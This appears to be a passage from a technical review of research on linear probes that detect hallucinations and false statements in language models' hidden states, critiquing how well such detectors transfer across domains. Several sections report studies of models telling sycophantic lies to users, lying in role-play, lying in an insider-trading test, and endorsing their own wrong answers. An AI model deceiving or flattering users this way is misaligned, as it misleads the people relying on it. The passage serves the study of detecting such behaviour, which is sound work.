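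Across the 42 combinations of training and test set, probes with a higher cosine lost less AUROC (r = 0.59). Azizian and colleagues infer that the angle causes the loss, but it accounts for only 35% of the variation, and a third factor, such as similar question formats, could produce both the higher cosine and the smaller loss. Their p-value of 0.00004 is also too small, because they calculated it as if the 42 combinations were independent, when they contain only 21 different cosines.

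They also trained sparse probes, with a penalty that forces each probe to use few of the 3,584 numbers. For most pairs of datasets, the numbers the two probes used overlapped by less than 15%. This is weaker evidence against a shared representation than it looks, because when several numbers carry the same information, a sparse probe picks among them more or less arbitrarily. Two probes can therefore measure the same thing with different numbers.

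Probes trained on six datasets did substantially worse on the seventh than a probe trained on that dataset, and neither a weighted combination of the six separate probes nor a more flexible mixture of small networks closed the gap. Azizian and colleagues conclude that models have several irreconcilable geometries of truth. But the strong version also predicts a gap. In the worked example, the probe trained on six datasets reaches 0.71 on the held-out dataset, while that dataset's own probe reaches 0.94 because it can also use the local cue. A better test would be whether performance on the held-out dataset rises with the number of training datasets.

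Whatever the explanation, this is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use such a detector. Azizian and colleagues tried to keep the share of wrong answers accepted as correct below 30% on an unfamiliar task. With an ordinary threshold, the average was 34%, and in a fifth of cases it was 69% or more. The most cautious method they tried lowered the average to 9%, but it also reduced the share of correct answers recognized from 52% to 24%. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of 16 detectors on 17 datasets, likewise found that access to a model's internals raises the best achievable performance but doesn't guarantee robust gains.

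*The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) compares the shifts themselves. They largely agree within a dataset and are nearly perpendicular between datasets, a roughly sevenfold difference in similarity. The paper suggests that datasets may contain different types of hallucination, or may differ in artefacts such as prompt templates, formatting and labelling rules. It favours the first explanation because the geometry is so consistent within each dataset. But that consistency doesn't favour either explanation, because items from one dataset share their template, formatting and labelling rules as well as their type of hallucination, so both explanations predict agreement within a dataset and disagreement between datasets.

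The same paper reports a correlation of 0.86 between cosine and transfer. This is higher than the correlation Azizian and colleagues report, but it is based on six pairs, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.16 to 0.98.

### A transfer matrix for six domains

Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) report the most pessimistic results in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* They studied individual neurons, the units inside each layer's perceptron, because earlier work had found that fewer than 0.1% of these predict hallucinations. For each item, they multiplied every neuron's activation by the size of its outgoing weights. They trained a sparse linear classifier on these products in each of six domains and tested each one in all six.

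The table gives the AUROC averaged over five models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. Each row is a training domain and each column a test domain.

| Trained on | General | Legal | Financial | Science | Moral | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 0.861 | 0.582 | 0.617 | 0.604 | 0.634 | 0.510 |
| Legal | 0.525 | 0.796 | 0.556 | 0.698 | 0.552 | 0.517 |
| Financial | 0.526 | 0.595 | 0.811 | 0.560 | 0.602 | 0.494 |
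| Science | 0.559 | 0.722 | 0.542 | 0.802 | 0.572 | 0.523 |
| Moral | 0.601 | 0.578 | 0.618 | 0.547 | 0.846 | 0.530 |
| Code | 0.470 | 0.507 | 0.508 | 0.542 | 0.508 | 0.585 |

The average is 0.783 on the diagonal and 0.563 off it. Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that different domains involve different populations of neurons and that the search for universal hallucination features may be misguided.

The tasks are a poor basis for such a broad conclusion. The financial task is to classify the sentiment of news sentences, the moral task is to judge whether conduct is acceptable, and the code task is to spot vulnerabilities. A model that calls a neutral sentence positive is wrong, but it hasn't invented anything. Only the general questions, from TriviaQA, resemble the factual claims that most hallucination detectors target. So the matrix is evidence against a universal error signal, but much weaker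 evidence about unsupported claims.

The classifiers could also easily have fit cues specific to their training domain, because each domain supplied only 1,000 items and each item had at least 322,000 features. With so many more features than items, many different sets of neurons will separate the training data about equally well. When Vaddi and Vaddi retrained their classifiers on the same domain with a different random seed, the overlap between the selected sets (neurons in both, divided by neurons in either) averaged 0.47. With that much variation between runs on the same data, differences between the neurons selected for different domains are hard to interpret.

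Test sets ranged from 26 to 264 items. With 26, the standard error of an AUROC near 0.5 is at least 0.11, so a single model's result in a single cell is unreliable. The averages are more reliable, and they show more transfer than the headline result suggests. Code errors are barely detectable even when the detector is trained on code. Excluding code, all 20 remaining transfer averages are above 0.5, with a mean of 0.59. The effect is small, but overlapping directions would produce it.

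The best transfer is between law and science, at 0.70 and 0.72. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest that both domains depend on structured logical reasoning. Both tasks are also multiple-choice tests, so a classifier could transfer between them by detecting how strongly the model favors one option.

Some results are far below 0.5. On Nemotron-Mini-4B, the classifier trained on code had an AUROC of 0.21 on moral judgements. Vaddi and Vaddi take such cases as evidence that neurons which predict mistakes in one domain predict correct answers in another. A simpler possibility is that the classifier learned which answer the model was about to give. If a model's mistakes in code are mostly false alarms and its mistakes in ethics are mostly missed wrongs, a classifier that detects an upcoming "yes" will rank the ethics items backwards, as with the reversed cue in the worked example. Testing this explanation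 would require comparing right and wrong answers among items where the model gave the same reply.

### Mistakes measured against a source

In other studies, a model writes text from a supplied document, and a claim counts as a hallucination if the document doesn't support it. Hallucination in this sense is closer to lack of support than a wrong multiple-choice answer is. CH-Wang and colleagues had Llama-2-13B summarize news articles, continue conversations using a given fact, and describe restaurants from a list of attributes. Annotators marked the unsupported spans, and the team trained probes to detect responses that contained any.

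The paper reports a lack of generalization between the tasks, but its F1 scores look different when compared with two of its baselines: a coin weighted to maximize F1 and the average log probability of the response.

| Tested on | Weighted coin | Log probability | Probe from other tasks | Probe from same task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 0.43 | 0.64 | 0.65 to 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Conversation | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.81 to 0.84 | 0.93 |
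| Restaurants | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.06 to 0.71 | 0.86 |

The transferred probes nearly match the probe trained on summaries when tested on news summaries, but they do no better than a coin flip on restaurant descriptions. The F1 of 0.06 comes from a probe trained on summaries, only 28% of which contained a hallucination. At its usual threshold, that probe must have missed nearly all the faulty restaurant descriptions. It may have ranked the descriptions better than this score suggests, but F1 doesn't measure ranking.

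No transferred probe beats plain log probability by more than 0.04 in any of the three tasks. Orgad and colleagues found the same pattern a year later with different tasks and another measure. But the log-probability detector had the advantage of a threshold tuned on the target task, so the comparison somewhat understates the probes' relative performance.

CH-Wang and colleagues also tested transfer between the model's own mistakes and artificial mistakes of the same kind. For the restaurants, they created the artificial mistakes by altering the attributes so that correct descriptions no longer matched them. A probe trained on these had an F1 of 0.99 on other artificial mistakes but 0.71 on the model's own, the same as the coin, even though the task and the definition of a mistake had not changed.

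One plausible reason is that the probe detects how unlikely the model would have been to write the words. An artificial mistake, such as naming a pub that is missing from the attributes, consists of words the model would probably not have written, while its own mistakes consist of words it did write. Such a probe would do very well on the artificial mistakes and poorly on the real ones. Whatever the reason, a failure to transfer can't always be attributed to a difference in the kind of mistake.

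*Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) used much more data and controlled the capacity of its probes more tightly. Its probes run on a separate model that reads the document, the question and the finished response, and they average that model's hidden states over the response. The paper trained them on 15,090 annotated responses from the RAGTruth benchmark, then tested them on RAGTruth's separate test set of 2,700 responses and on a different benchmark, HaluEval. The ranges cover four reading models.

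| Test set | AUROC |
|---|---|
| RAGTruth, all tasks | 0.879 to 0.894 |
| HaluEval, question answering | 0.837 to 0.943 |
| HaluEval, dialogue | 0.682 to 0.804 |
| HaluEval, summarization | 0.643 to 0.704 |

All of these results are well above chance, and on question answering the probes lose almost nothing in transfer. But the weakest result is on summarization, even though RAGTruth includes summarization and lacks dialogue. The probes score 0.10 to 0.17 lower on HaluEval's summaries than on RAGTruth's. Rathmayr and colleagues write that what transfers is "narrower than a shared task label suggests".

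The paper directly checks whether response length explains the probe's performance. Length alone has an AUROC of 0.664 on RAGTruth, but comparing only responses of similar length lowers the best probe's AUROC just slightly, from 0.894 to 0.881. The paper reports this check for RAGTruth but not for HaluEval, so length could still play a part in the transfer. It also points out that RAGTruth's training and test data follow the same annotation rules, so a high score there could mean that the probe has learned those rules. The HaluEval question-answering result is evidence against that, but the summarization result leaves the possibility open.

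Another of their comparisons bears on whether false claims and claims missing from a source share a direction. The team trained probes on question-answering data labelled only for whether the answer was correct, with no document in the input. On RAGTruth, these probes had an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.72. So some of what they learned about factual correctness carries over to agreement with a document, though they did far worse than probes trained on RAGTruth. The true overlap may be larger, because these probes ran on models loaded with less precise weights and lacked the limit on capacity that the others had. In the main experiments, limiting capacity alone raised AUROC by 0.03 to 0.10.

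### From trivia to sums and word problems

Error detectors transfer well within arithmetic. Sun and colleagues took the error detectors they had trained on isolated three-digit additions, such as 327 + 471, and applied them without further training to GSM8K word problems that need only addition. The model, Gemma 2 2B, wrote each step as an equation, and the detectors read its hidden state at the equals sign. On 685 steps, roughly half of them wrong, the detectors were right about 85% of the time, nearly as often as detectors trained on such steps.

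This is clear evidence of a shared representation, but only of numbers. Some of these detectors work by recovering the digit the model is about to write and the correct digit, then checking whether they differ. The model could represent each digit the same way in a bare sum as in a word problem without having any general marker of unsupported claims. Whether two digits differ isn't a linear function of either digit, so a linear probe trained on names could miss this information.

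Transfer from facts to arithmetic is less consistent. The probes in *No Answer Needed*, which used hidden states from the question alone and were trained only on trivia, stayed near chance on GSM8K but predicted success on simple sums, such as "What is 5 plus 2?", with an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.86 in all six models tested. A classifier trained on the same trivia but given only a text embedding of each question (a vector that summarizes its meaning) scored 0.34 to 0.53 on the sums. The probes were therefore using something in the model's hidden states that the embedding did not supply in usable form.

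This result is a problem for the paper's view that factual and arithmetic correctness may lie along distinct directions. The trivia direction works on sums but not on word problems, which suggests that the obstacle is the word problem rather than the arithmetic. At the end of a question that takes several steps, the model may not yet have worked out which numbers to add. Sun and colleagues read the state at each equals sign, after the model has worked this out. A natural next experiment would be to try a trivia-trained probe at that position.

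The failure on GSM8K also depends partly on the layer. For Llama 3.3 70B, the researchers used layer 76 of 80 because it was best for trivia. The AUROC on GSM8K was 0.50 at that layer and 0.63 at layer 32. Some information about success is available at the end of the question, even though the transfer from trivia failed. Probes trained on GSM8K itself had an accuracy of about 0.65 to 0.67, compared with 0.50 for probes trained on trivia. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), which trains its probes on mathematics, reports test scores on GSM8K of 0.77 for a model specialized in mathematics and 0.64 for a general reasoning model.

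*No Answer Needed* suggests that the trivia direction, when it does transfer, may be measuring confidence. Some models replied "I don't know" to some questions even though the prompt pressed them for an answer, and these questions lay further towards the "wrong" end of the direction than the ones the models tried and failed to answer. When asked for birth years, Mistral 7B's highest-scoring correct answers were for Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein. On sums, the largest model's stated percentage confidence predicted its mistakes better than the direction did, with an AUROC of 0.91 against 0.84.

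## General and domain-specific directions for truth

A probe can transfer only partially to a new domain because it mixes a direction shared across domains with a local one, specific to the domain it was trained on. The shared part can look larger or smaller depending on how researchers compare the probes. Suppose probes trained on domains A and B have weights w_A = (1, 1, 0) and w_B = (1, 0, 1). Both include the shared direction (1, 0, 0), and each adds its own local direction.

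The ordinary cosine between these probes is 1/(√2 × √2) = 0.5. The Mahalanobis cosine also takes account of Σ, the covariance matrix of the hidden states in the test data, which records how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together:

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = (w_A·Σw_B) / (√(w_A·Σw_A) × √(w_B·Σw_B))

If the first number has a variance of 4, the others have a variance of 1, and the three are uncorrelated, then Σ = diag(4, 1, 1). The numerator is 4 and each square root is √5, so the Mahalanobis cosine is 4/5 = 0.8. This is also the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test items. It is higher than 0.5 because most of the variation in each score comes from the number they share.

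Earlier work had suggested such mixtures. Truth probes often fail on negated sentences, and Bürger and colleagues (2024) explained this by finding two directions, one that separates true from false statements in general and one that reverses under negation. Liu and colleagues (2024) found that probes trained on one dataset lost about 25% of their accuracy on others, while probes trained on more than 40 datasets transferred much more reliably.

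### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, propose that a model has truth directions of every degree of generality at once, from ones that work everywhere to ones that work in a single domain. They tested this mainly on Llama-3.3-70B, with five kinds of statement:

- definitional, such as "A triangle has three sides"
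- empirical, such as the number of human chromosomes
- logical, such as 99 < 100
- fictional, such as Captain America's real name
- ethical, in which the reply to a described action is "This is wrong" or "This is not wrong"

Google's Gemini 3 Pro generated about 1,200 statements for each of the first four sets, half of them true, and 4,000 ethical examples came from an existing dataset. The team presented each statement as the probed model's reply and averaged the hidden states over its tokens. The probes therefore classified claims given to the model rather than mistakes it had made itself.

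Two further datasets contain lies. One covers sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear. The team asked the model multiple-choice science and mathematics questions, then asked them again as a user with impressive credentials who preferred a particular answer. They counted it as a lie if the model switched from its original answer to the user's. The matching honest cases had the same question and user biography, but the user preferred the answer the model had already given.

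The expectation-inverted set begins with a request to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. A true statement goes against this request, so the team labelled true statements as lies and false ones as honest.

Within each dataset, the probes had an AUROC above 0.95. Probes trained on any one of the five truth types also worked on the other four. The definitional-truth probe, for instance, scored 0.99 on empirical truth. But these probes scored only about 0.55 on the two sets of lies. Probes trained on the lies also transferred poorly to the truth types. The sycophancy probe scored 0.60 on definitional truth, and the expectation-inverted probe scored about 0.28 on the truth types. The expectation-inverted probe's training labels were reversed, so a score that far below 0.5 makes sense if the probe partly measures literal truth.

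When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the domains together, it did well on every domain, about as well as the best individual probes. They conclude that general directions exist but that training on a single domain fails to find them.

The evidence doesn't fully support that conclusion. Their cross-validation held out statements but not domains, so the joint probe was tested only on domains it had trained on. Azizian and colleagues' summed probe had already shown that a single direction can work in several domains that have little in common. A direction that flags false statements in the five truth sets and true statements in the expectation-inverted set also can't be measuring literal truth. It might measure honesty in context, or it might just add up several local directions.

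Sycophancy also seems to become more distinct during post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into a chat model. Probes trained on the truth types other than ethics had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the base versions of Llama-70B and Llama-8B, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. In two Qwen models, this drop appeared only when the team penalized large probe weights more heavily.

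### Why the weighted cosine predicts transfer

Across pairs of datasets, the Mahalanobis cosine explained 98% of the variation in transfer AUROC, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. Ordinary cosines were close to zero for most pairs, including some that transferred almost perfectly. Llama's hidden states have 8,192 numbers, but nearly all their variation lies along at most a couple of hundred directions. Two probes can therefore differ in thousands of weights and still give similar scores. This weakens the case that nearly perpendicular probes must measure different things.

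An R² of 0.98 sounds like a discovery about truth, but it is mostly a fact about linear probes. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, derive it mathematically. As in the earlier worked example, a transferred probe whose average scores for mistaken and correct items are d standard deviations apart has an AUROC of Φ(d/√2). If the two classes are equally common and the target domain's own probe separates them almost perfectly, the Mahalanobis cosine between the two probes is close to d/√(4 + d²). Both formulas level off as d grows, so plotting one against the other gives nearly a straight line:

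| d | Mahalanobis cosine | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

The relationship held in three models and on 24 datasets, with R² always at least 0.93. It held just as well on the datasets about classifying gender. The fit is weaker for probes that use the difference between class averages (R² = 0.79), and in simulations it also weakens when one class is much rarer than the other.

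The Mahalanobis cosine can't predict transfer to an unlabelled domain either, because calculating it requires a probe trained on labelled data from that domain. With those labels, researchers could measure the transfer directly. It is useful for showing how much two probes overlap even when their ordinary cosine is near zero.

### Removing one direction at a time

To separate general from local directions, Ying and colleagues adapted a method called iterative nullspace projection, or INLP. It trains a probe with direction w, then removes the part of every hidden state that lies along w:

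h′ = h − ((w·h) / (w·w)) w

For h = (3, 1, 2) and w = (1, 1, 0), w·h = 4 and w·w = 2, so h′ = (3, 1, 2) − 2 × (1, 1, 0) = (1, −1, 2). Then w·h′ = 0, and the same is true for every other state, so the old probe now gives every item the same score. A new probe has to use a direction at right angles to the first. Repeating the process until a new probe does no better than chance gives a series of perpendicular directions.

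The stratified version of INLP starts with all the domains together, and the directions it finds there count as general. After removing those, the team looked for directions that worked in a subset of domains, such as definitional, empirical and fictional truth, and removed them too. Finally, they ran INLP on each domain separately. The main text lists 14 directions removed before this last stage, but the appendix gives 21 in one place and 22 in another.

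The general directions worked in every domain. The accuracy of the first general direction ranged from 85% on logical statements to 100% on an existing test in which a model lies about insider trading. The directions from the last stage were each accurate in their own domain but close to chance in the others.

The local directions are the more informative result. They show that the hidden states contain information that predicts the labels in one domain but is nearly useless in the others. That information might concern a special kind of truth or a quirk of the dataset, such as the way Gemini phrased its false definitions, since either would produce the same pattern.

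INLP can find several general directions even if the model represents truth in only one way. Suppose mistakes shift the hidden states by δ = (1, 1), and within each class the first number has a variance of 4 and the second a variance of 1. The best probe is w = (0.25, 1), which gives less weight to the noisier number, and its AUROC is 0.79. INLP removes w, but w and δ point in different directions, so part of the shift remains. A second probe, perpendicular to w, can use what remains to reach an AUROC of 0.60.

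### Erasing a label with LEACE

A method called LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) removes the whole shift at once. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, describe it in three steps. First, rescale the states so that they vary equally in all directions. Next, remove the directions that correlate with the label. Then undo the rescaling. For a label with two values, this comes to:

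r(h) = h − ((w·(h − μ)) / (w·δ)) δ, where w = Σ⁻¹δ

Here μ is the average of all the hidden states, and δ is the average for mistaken items minus the average for correct ones. LEACE measures each state along w, as a probe would, but moves it along δ. If the two classes are equally common, the average mistaken state is μ + δ/2. The fraction for that state is then 1/2, so LEACE moves it to μ, and it moves the average correct state there too.

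Belrose and colleagues prove that, for the logistic loss and every other convex loss, no linear classifier can do better than a constant guess if and only if the classes have the same average state. Replacing all the scores in a class with their average never increases the expected loss when the loss is convex. If the class averages are equal, this replacement gives a constant guess, which therefore does at least as well as the classifier.

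*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out two limits of this guarantee. A nonlinear classifier may still recover the label, and a linear score can have an AUROC other than 0.5 even when the averages are equal. Suppose three mistaken items score −1, −1 and 2 and three correct items all score 0. Both averages are 0, but the mistaken item scores higher in only a third of the mistaken-correct pairs, so the AUROC is 0.33. *MUtE* (Saillenfest, 2026) describes general nonlinear erasure as an open problem.

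Ying and colleagues used LEACE to erase one truth type at a time, then trained new probes on the altered states and repeated all the transfer tests. The AUROC in the erased domain fell to about 0.5, as expected from the theorem. Probes for the other truth types remained nearly perfect in their own domains, so they didn't need the erased information. However, while some pairs of those domains still transferred well, others now failed completely.

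Erasing one domain's shift would reduce transfer between the others even if the model had one direction shared by all domains and one local direction for each. Suppose three domains have the shifts (1, 1, 0, 0), (1, 0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0, 1), and the states vary equally in every direction. Erasing the first domain's shift lowers the cosine between the other two from 0.5 to 0.33, because it removes part of what they share. But in this setup every remaining pair would lose the same amount. The uneven losses in the experiment are better evidence that some directions are shared by several domains but not all.

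The team also fitted a model that assigns "capacity" to every possible group of domains, and groups of three to six received the most. They say this mathematically validates their hypothesis. However, the fitting procedure penalizes total capacity, so it favors explaining many transfer results with one shared group over several smaller ones. The model's tendency toward partly shared directions therefore comes in part from the fitting procedure.

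### How many dimensions the signal occupies

The theorem behind LEACE also affects how to interpret claims that the error signal is one-dimensional. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* studied three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on three datasets that supply correct and incorrect answers. The table gives the average AUROC.

| Information available to the classifier | AUROC |
|---|---|
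| Position along δ only | 0.834 |
| δ and four other directions | 0.891 |
| Full hidden state, with a penalty on large weights | 0.952 |
| Full hidden state after removing δ | 0.499 |

Removing δ makes the two class averages equal, so linear classifiers should fail however many dimensions the signal occupies. For example, if mistakes shifted ten unrelated features by one unit each, δ would be the sum of all ten shifts, and removing it would make all ten pairs of averages equal. The collapse to 0.499 should therefore occur whether or not a single shift dominates the signal, although the paper takes it as evidence that one does.

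The other results suggest that mistaken and correct states differ mainly in their averages rather than in their spread. A small neural network did no better than a linear probe, with a difference of at most 0.002 in any condition. Adjusting δ for the covariance of the states raised its AUROC from 0.834 to 0.920, which closed most of the gap to the full probe.

A small pilot in the same paper tested the direction learned from supplied answers on 817 answers that Qwen2.5-7B had written itself. The AUROC fell to 0.477, compared with 0.943 for a probe on supplied answers. Results on supplied answers may therefore not carry over to text the model writes, which is what error detectors have to work on. None of the five truth sets of Ying and colleagues test this.

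Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Confidence Manifold* that the signal occupies two to eight dimensions. They tested 11 models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, using partial least squares, which finds the directions that vary most closely with the label. Performance peaked with two to eight directions and then fell. In GPT-2, it dropped from 0.76 with three directions to 0.62 with 32.

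The peak depends partly on how much labelled data the researchers had, since each extra direction gives the classifier another chance to fit noise. The peak also doesn't show that those few directions contain all the useful information. An ordinary probe on GPT-2's full hidden states scored 0.80.

Cho and colleagues found that, within the small subspace, assigning each state to the nearer of two points, the average correct state and the average incorrect state, worked about as well as a trained classifier. Using two or three points per class made the results worse. This agrees with the finding that correct and incorrect states differ mainly in their averages.

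Erasure and steering can't show how many dimensions a signal has, so Cho and colleagues rely on distributed alignment search. Erasing one direction is enough to stop a linear classifier from recovering a two-way label, whether the signal has one dimension or eight. Steering along a direction tests whether that direction matters, but not how many others do. Distributed alignment search looks for a few directions such that swapping the parts of a correct and an incorrect state that lie along them reverses the predicted label.

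In five models, the search worked best with one to five directions, though the differences were sometimes small. Llama-3B, for example, scored 0.944 with three directions and 0.935 with 32. Cho and colleagues call five an upper bound on the causal dimensions, but a peak in performance doesn't establish a bound. All of these tests used TruthfulQA, so the low number doesn't show that different domains share any dimensions. The signal could use a different five dimensions in each domain.

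### Steering along general and local directions

Ying and colleagues also tested whether changing the hidden states along these directions affects the model's answers. They used Llama-8B and 1,024 factual questions from SimpleQA. For each question, they paired the correct answer with a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name, and measured:

difference = log P(correct answer) − log P(wrong answer)

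They then added a fixed multiple of each direction to the output of layer 15's perceptron and measured how the difference changed. The 14 local directions raised it by 0.05 on average, which increases the odds of the correct answer over the wrong one by about 5%. The general direction lowered it by 0.07, which reduces those odds by about 7%. Both effects were larger (+0.10 and −0.11) when the model initially gave the correct answer a much higher probability than the wrong one, and close to zero when it gave the wrong answer the higher probability.

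The effective local directions worked mainly by making the wrong answer less likely. The general direction made both answers more likely, but raised the probability of the wrong one more.

Ying and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that SimpleQA is about facts, as are many of the datasets behind the local directions, while the general direction also reflects sycophancy. The local direction for sycophancy did even more harm than the general one, which supports this explanation. The second is that the general direction is just a combination of local ones. A probe can use the combination to flag false statements, even if only the local directions influence what the model writes.

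The second explanation would count against a shared representation, but this experiment can't show that it is correct. The team acknowledges that the effects are small and reports no comparison with random directions of the same size. They also compare an average over 14 local directions with a single general one, on questions that favor directions learned from facts. A fairer test would steer along both kinds of direction in several domains, including some that weren't used to find either.

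### Whether the general direction is itself a confound

Joint training keeps any cue that accompanies mistakes in every dataset, so a general direction could itself be a confound.

Negation is an obvious candidate for a spurious feature in the truth datasets of Ying and colleagues. They told Gemini to make false statements by negating true ones, and suggested adding "not" or "no" as one method. Those words should therefore be more common in false statements, and a probe could use them to transfer between four of the five truth types. Transfer to and from the fifth type, ethics, is harder to explain this way, because "This is not wrong" can be true or false depending on the action. This suggests that the probes use more than negation, but the team lists spurious features of the generated text among the study's limitations.

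The way researchers build a benchmark can also create a cue. *PARALLAX* (2026) notes that GPT-4 wrote answer pairs for MedHallu, a medical benchmark, with the reference answer in its prompt. The paper argues that a direction trained on these pairs measures agreement with the surface text instead of hallucination. Training on several benchmarks would not remove this problem if their makers all used similar methods.

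*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) warns that truth probes may generalize well because they track how coherent or likely a claim is, rather than whether it is true. The paper compared false claims that people of a particular era believed with claims that were false even by that era's standards. The direction separating these two groups was nearly perpendicular to the truth direction, so the truth probe probably measures more than how believable a claim once was. However, this comparison doesn't rule out that the probe tracks how likely a claim is in the model's own training text.

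*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel et al., 2025) gives a reason to expect models to learn something general about truth. It studies a simple setting in which true statements tend to appear alongside other true statements, so knowing whether earlier statements were true helps a model predict later ones. The models first memorized individual facts and later learned to separate true from false statements linearly. However, a model could also make these predictions by representing how reliable a text seems, which would correlate with truth in most of its training data without being the same thing.

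Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, disputes the finding that sycophancy is separate from other falsehoods. Probes trained on sycophancy prompts and tested on true and false statements had an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.85 in three models, but 0.61 in a fourth. Pandey argues that ordinary probes pick up too much local variation and that the difference between class averages better captures what sycophancy and other falsehoods share.

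The two studies labelled different things, however. Pandey's probes learned to detect whether the user's stated opinion was wrong, using the hidden state before the model replied, while Ying and colleagues' probes had to detect whether the model had abandoned its own answer. Recognizing a user's false claim is much closer to recognizing other false statements, so good transfer in Pandey's study is compatible with poor transfer in the earlier one. Pandey's explanation also has a problem, because the appendix describes the successful probes as ordinary logistic regressions on the full hidden state.

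Another possible confound is that some of what sycophancy and falsehood share may come from evaluating statements in general. Pandey found that in Llama-3.1-8B, 41 of the 100 internal features most associated with sycophancy were also among the top 100 for false statements. But 24 of the 100 sycophancy features were also among the top 100 for a control task, judging whether film reviews were positive or negative. That is far more than chance would produce.

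Other evidence suggests that general directions do not work for every kind of claim. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that factual truth appears in early layers but becomes distinct from features such as negation only in the middle layers, while arithmetic truth keeps developing through the late layers. A detector that uses a single layer may therefore work better on factual claims than on arithmetic, or the reverse. The paper also reports that transfer could fall to chance when judging a claim required counting the items in a list of more than two, even if the model had learned the underlying facts.

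Cho and colleagues first trained probes only on TruthfulQA. These had an average AUROC of 0.39 to 0.66 on three other datasets, which covered science questions, commonsense questions and factual claims. They then ran the stricter test of leaving a dataset out of joint training, with probes trained on three datasets at a time and tested on a fourth. The average rose to between 0.73 and 0.91 in five instruction-tuned models but stayed between 0.50 and 0.56 in three GPT-2 models.

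The improvement is evidence for a general direction, but one well-matched training set might have produced most of it. The single-dataset probes were all trained on TruthfulQA, whose questions target popular misconceptions, while the joint training sets also included ordinary questions that are more like the test questions. Comparing probes trained on each of the three datasets alone with a probe trained on all three would show whether one dataset was responsible.

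Cho and colleagues left a fifth dataset, HaluEval, out of these averages. Probes trained on TruthfulQA had AUROCs between 0.18 and 0.47 on HaluEval, while a probe trained on HaluEval itself reached 0.99. They describe the TruthfulQA and HaluEval directions as essentially perpendicular, because the absolute value of their ordinary cosine is 0.08. But a perpendicular direction should give an AUROC of about 0.5. By the formula for the Mahalanobis cosine, an AUROC of 0.18 corresponds to a cosine of about −0.5, so at least one probe ranked the items substantially backwards. A probe can be trained jointly on such datasets to seek a compromise, but a direction that works on both may have little to do with what either probe originally measured.

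The three test datasets also make it hard to separate correctness from confidence. When Cho and colleagues asked Qwen2-7B to judge the answers in these datasets, the probability it gave to "true" had an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.95. On TruthfulQA, the same method did much worse. The joint probes therefore succeeded on the kind of questions where the model's own judgment is usually right, and a direction that tracked that judgment would have transferred just as well.

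## Uncertainty as an explanation of transfer

A language model tends to be less certain when it invents a date or gets a calculation wrong than when it recalls the date or calculates correctly. In the simplest version of the confound account, a detector trained on invented dates could learn a direction for uncertainty, and it would then flag wrong sums too.

Obeso and colleagues' detectors also worked on text that other models had written, so the uncertainty has to belong to the model whose hidden states the detector receives.

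### Uncertainty that the output does not show

The entropy measures capture a model's uncertainty over tokens and over meanings. The model's hidden states can also contain information about its confidence that doesn't show in its output.

Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, found evidence of such internal confidence in Gemma 3 27B. The model answered 7,227 trivia questions, always choosing its most probable next token. The team then showed the model each of its answers and asked whether the answer was correct. The model endorsed 68% of its wrong answers. Among the wrong answers, log probability was no better than chance at predicting which ones the model would reject, with an AUROC of 0.48. The best combination of observable signals, including the model's stated confidence, reached 0.72. A linear probe on the model's activations at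 the line break right after the answer reached 0.96.

The model attends only to earlier text, so the hidden state at the line break can't contain anything from the later request to check the answer. The probe predicted the model's verdict, which is often wrong, so 0.96 doesn't measure how well the probe detects mistakes. But the result shows that a model can have an internal evaluation of its answer that its token probabilities don't reveal. A detector could be using that evaluation even if its scores are only weakly related to token entropy.

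### How well uncertainty alone can do

Suppose mistaken and correct answers differ only in uncertainty. Uncertainty is normally distributed with the same variance in both groups, and mistaken answers are 1.5 standard deviations more uncertain on average. A detector that measures uncertainty perfectly then has

AUROC = Φ(1.5/√2) = Φ(1.06) ≈ 0.86

This is about what the linear probes of Obeso and colleagues scored on mathematics, and the calculation assumes no representation of support whatsoever.

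Beating an entropy baseline doesn't refute the uncertainty hypothesis either, because the baseline may be a poor measure of uncertainty. Suppose token entropy equals the model's true uncertainty plus independent noise with a standard deviation of one. Its AUROC is then Φ(1.5/2), or 0.77. The detector scores 0.09 higher even though it measures only uncertainty. Averaging four such measures, each with its own noise, would raise the baseline to 0.83 and remove most of the detector's lead.

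Real baselines are noisy. If a model gives the same wrong answer 90% of the time, ten samples will all give that answer in 35% of cases, making the estimated semantic entropy zero. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) also notes that uncertainty measures correlate with text length, which skews comparisons.

*Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* shows how much the measured gain from hidden states can depend on the baseline. Its baseline combines token probabilities, agreement between samples, the wording and format of the answer, and the prompt. On multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, adding hidden states to this baseline raised the AUROC for Llama-3.1-8B from 0.747 to 0.806. When the baseline also included the full text of the model's response, the gain fell from 0.060 to 0.039. Removing the probability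 and sampling signals increased the gain, but only because it made the baseline worse.

On the paper's other task, recalling the official identifiers of software weaknesses and attack techniques, the gain was only about 0.004. The baseline already had an AUROC of at least 0.97, which left almost no room for improvement, so the small gain is weak evidence about hidden states in general.

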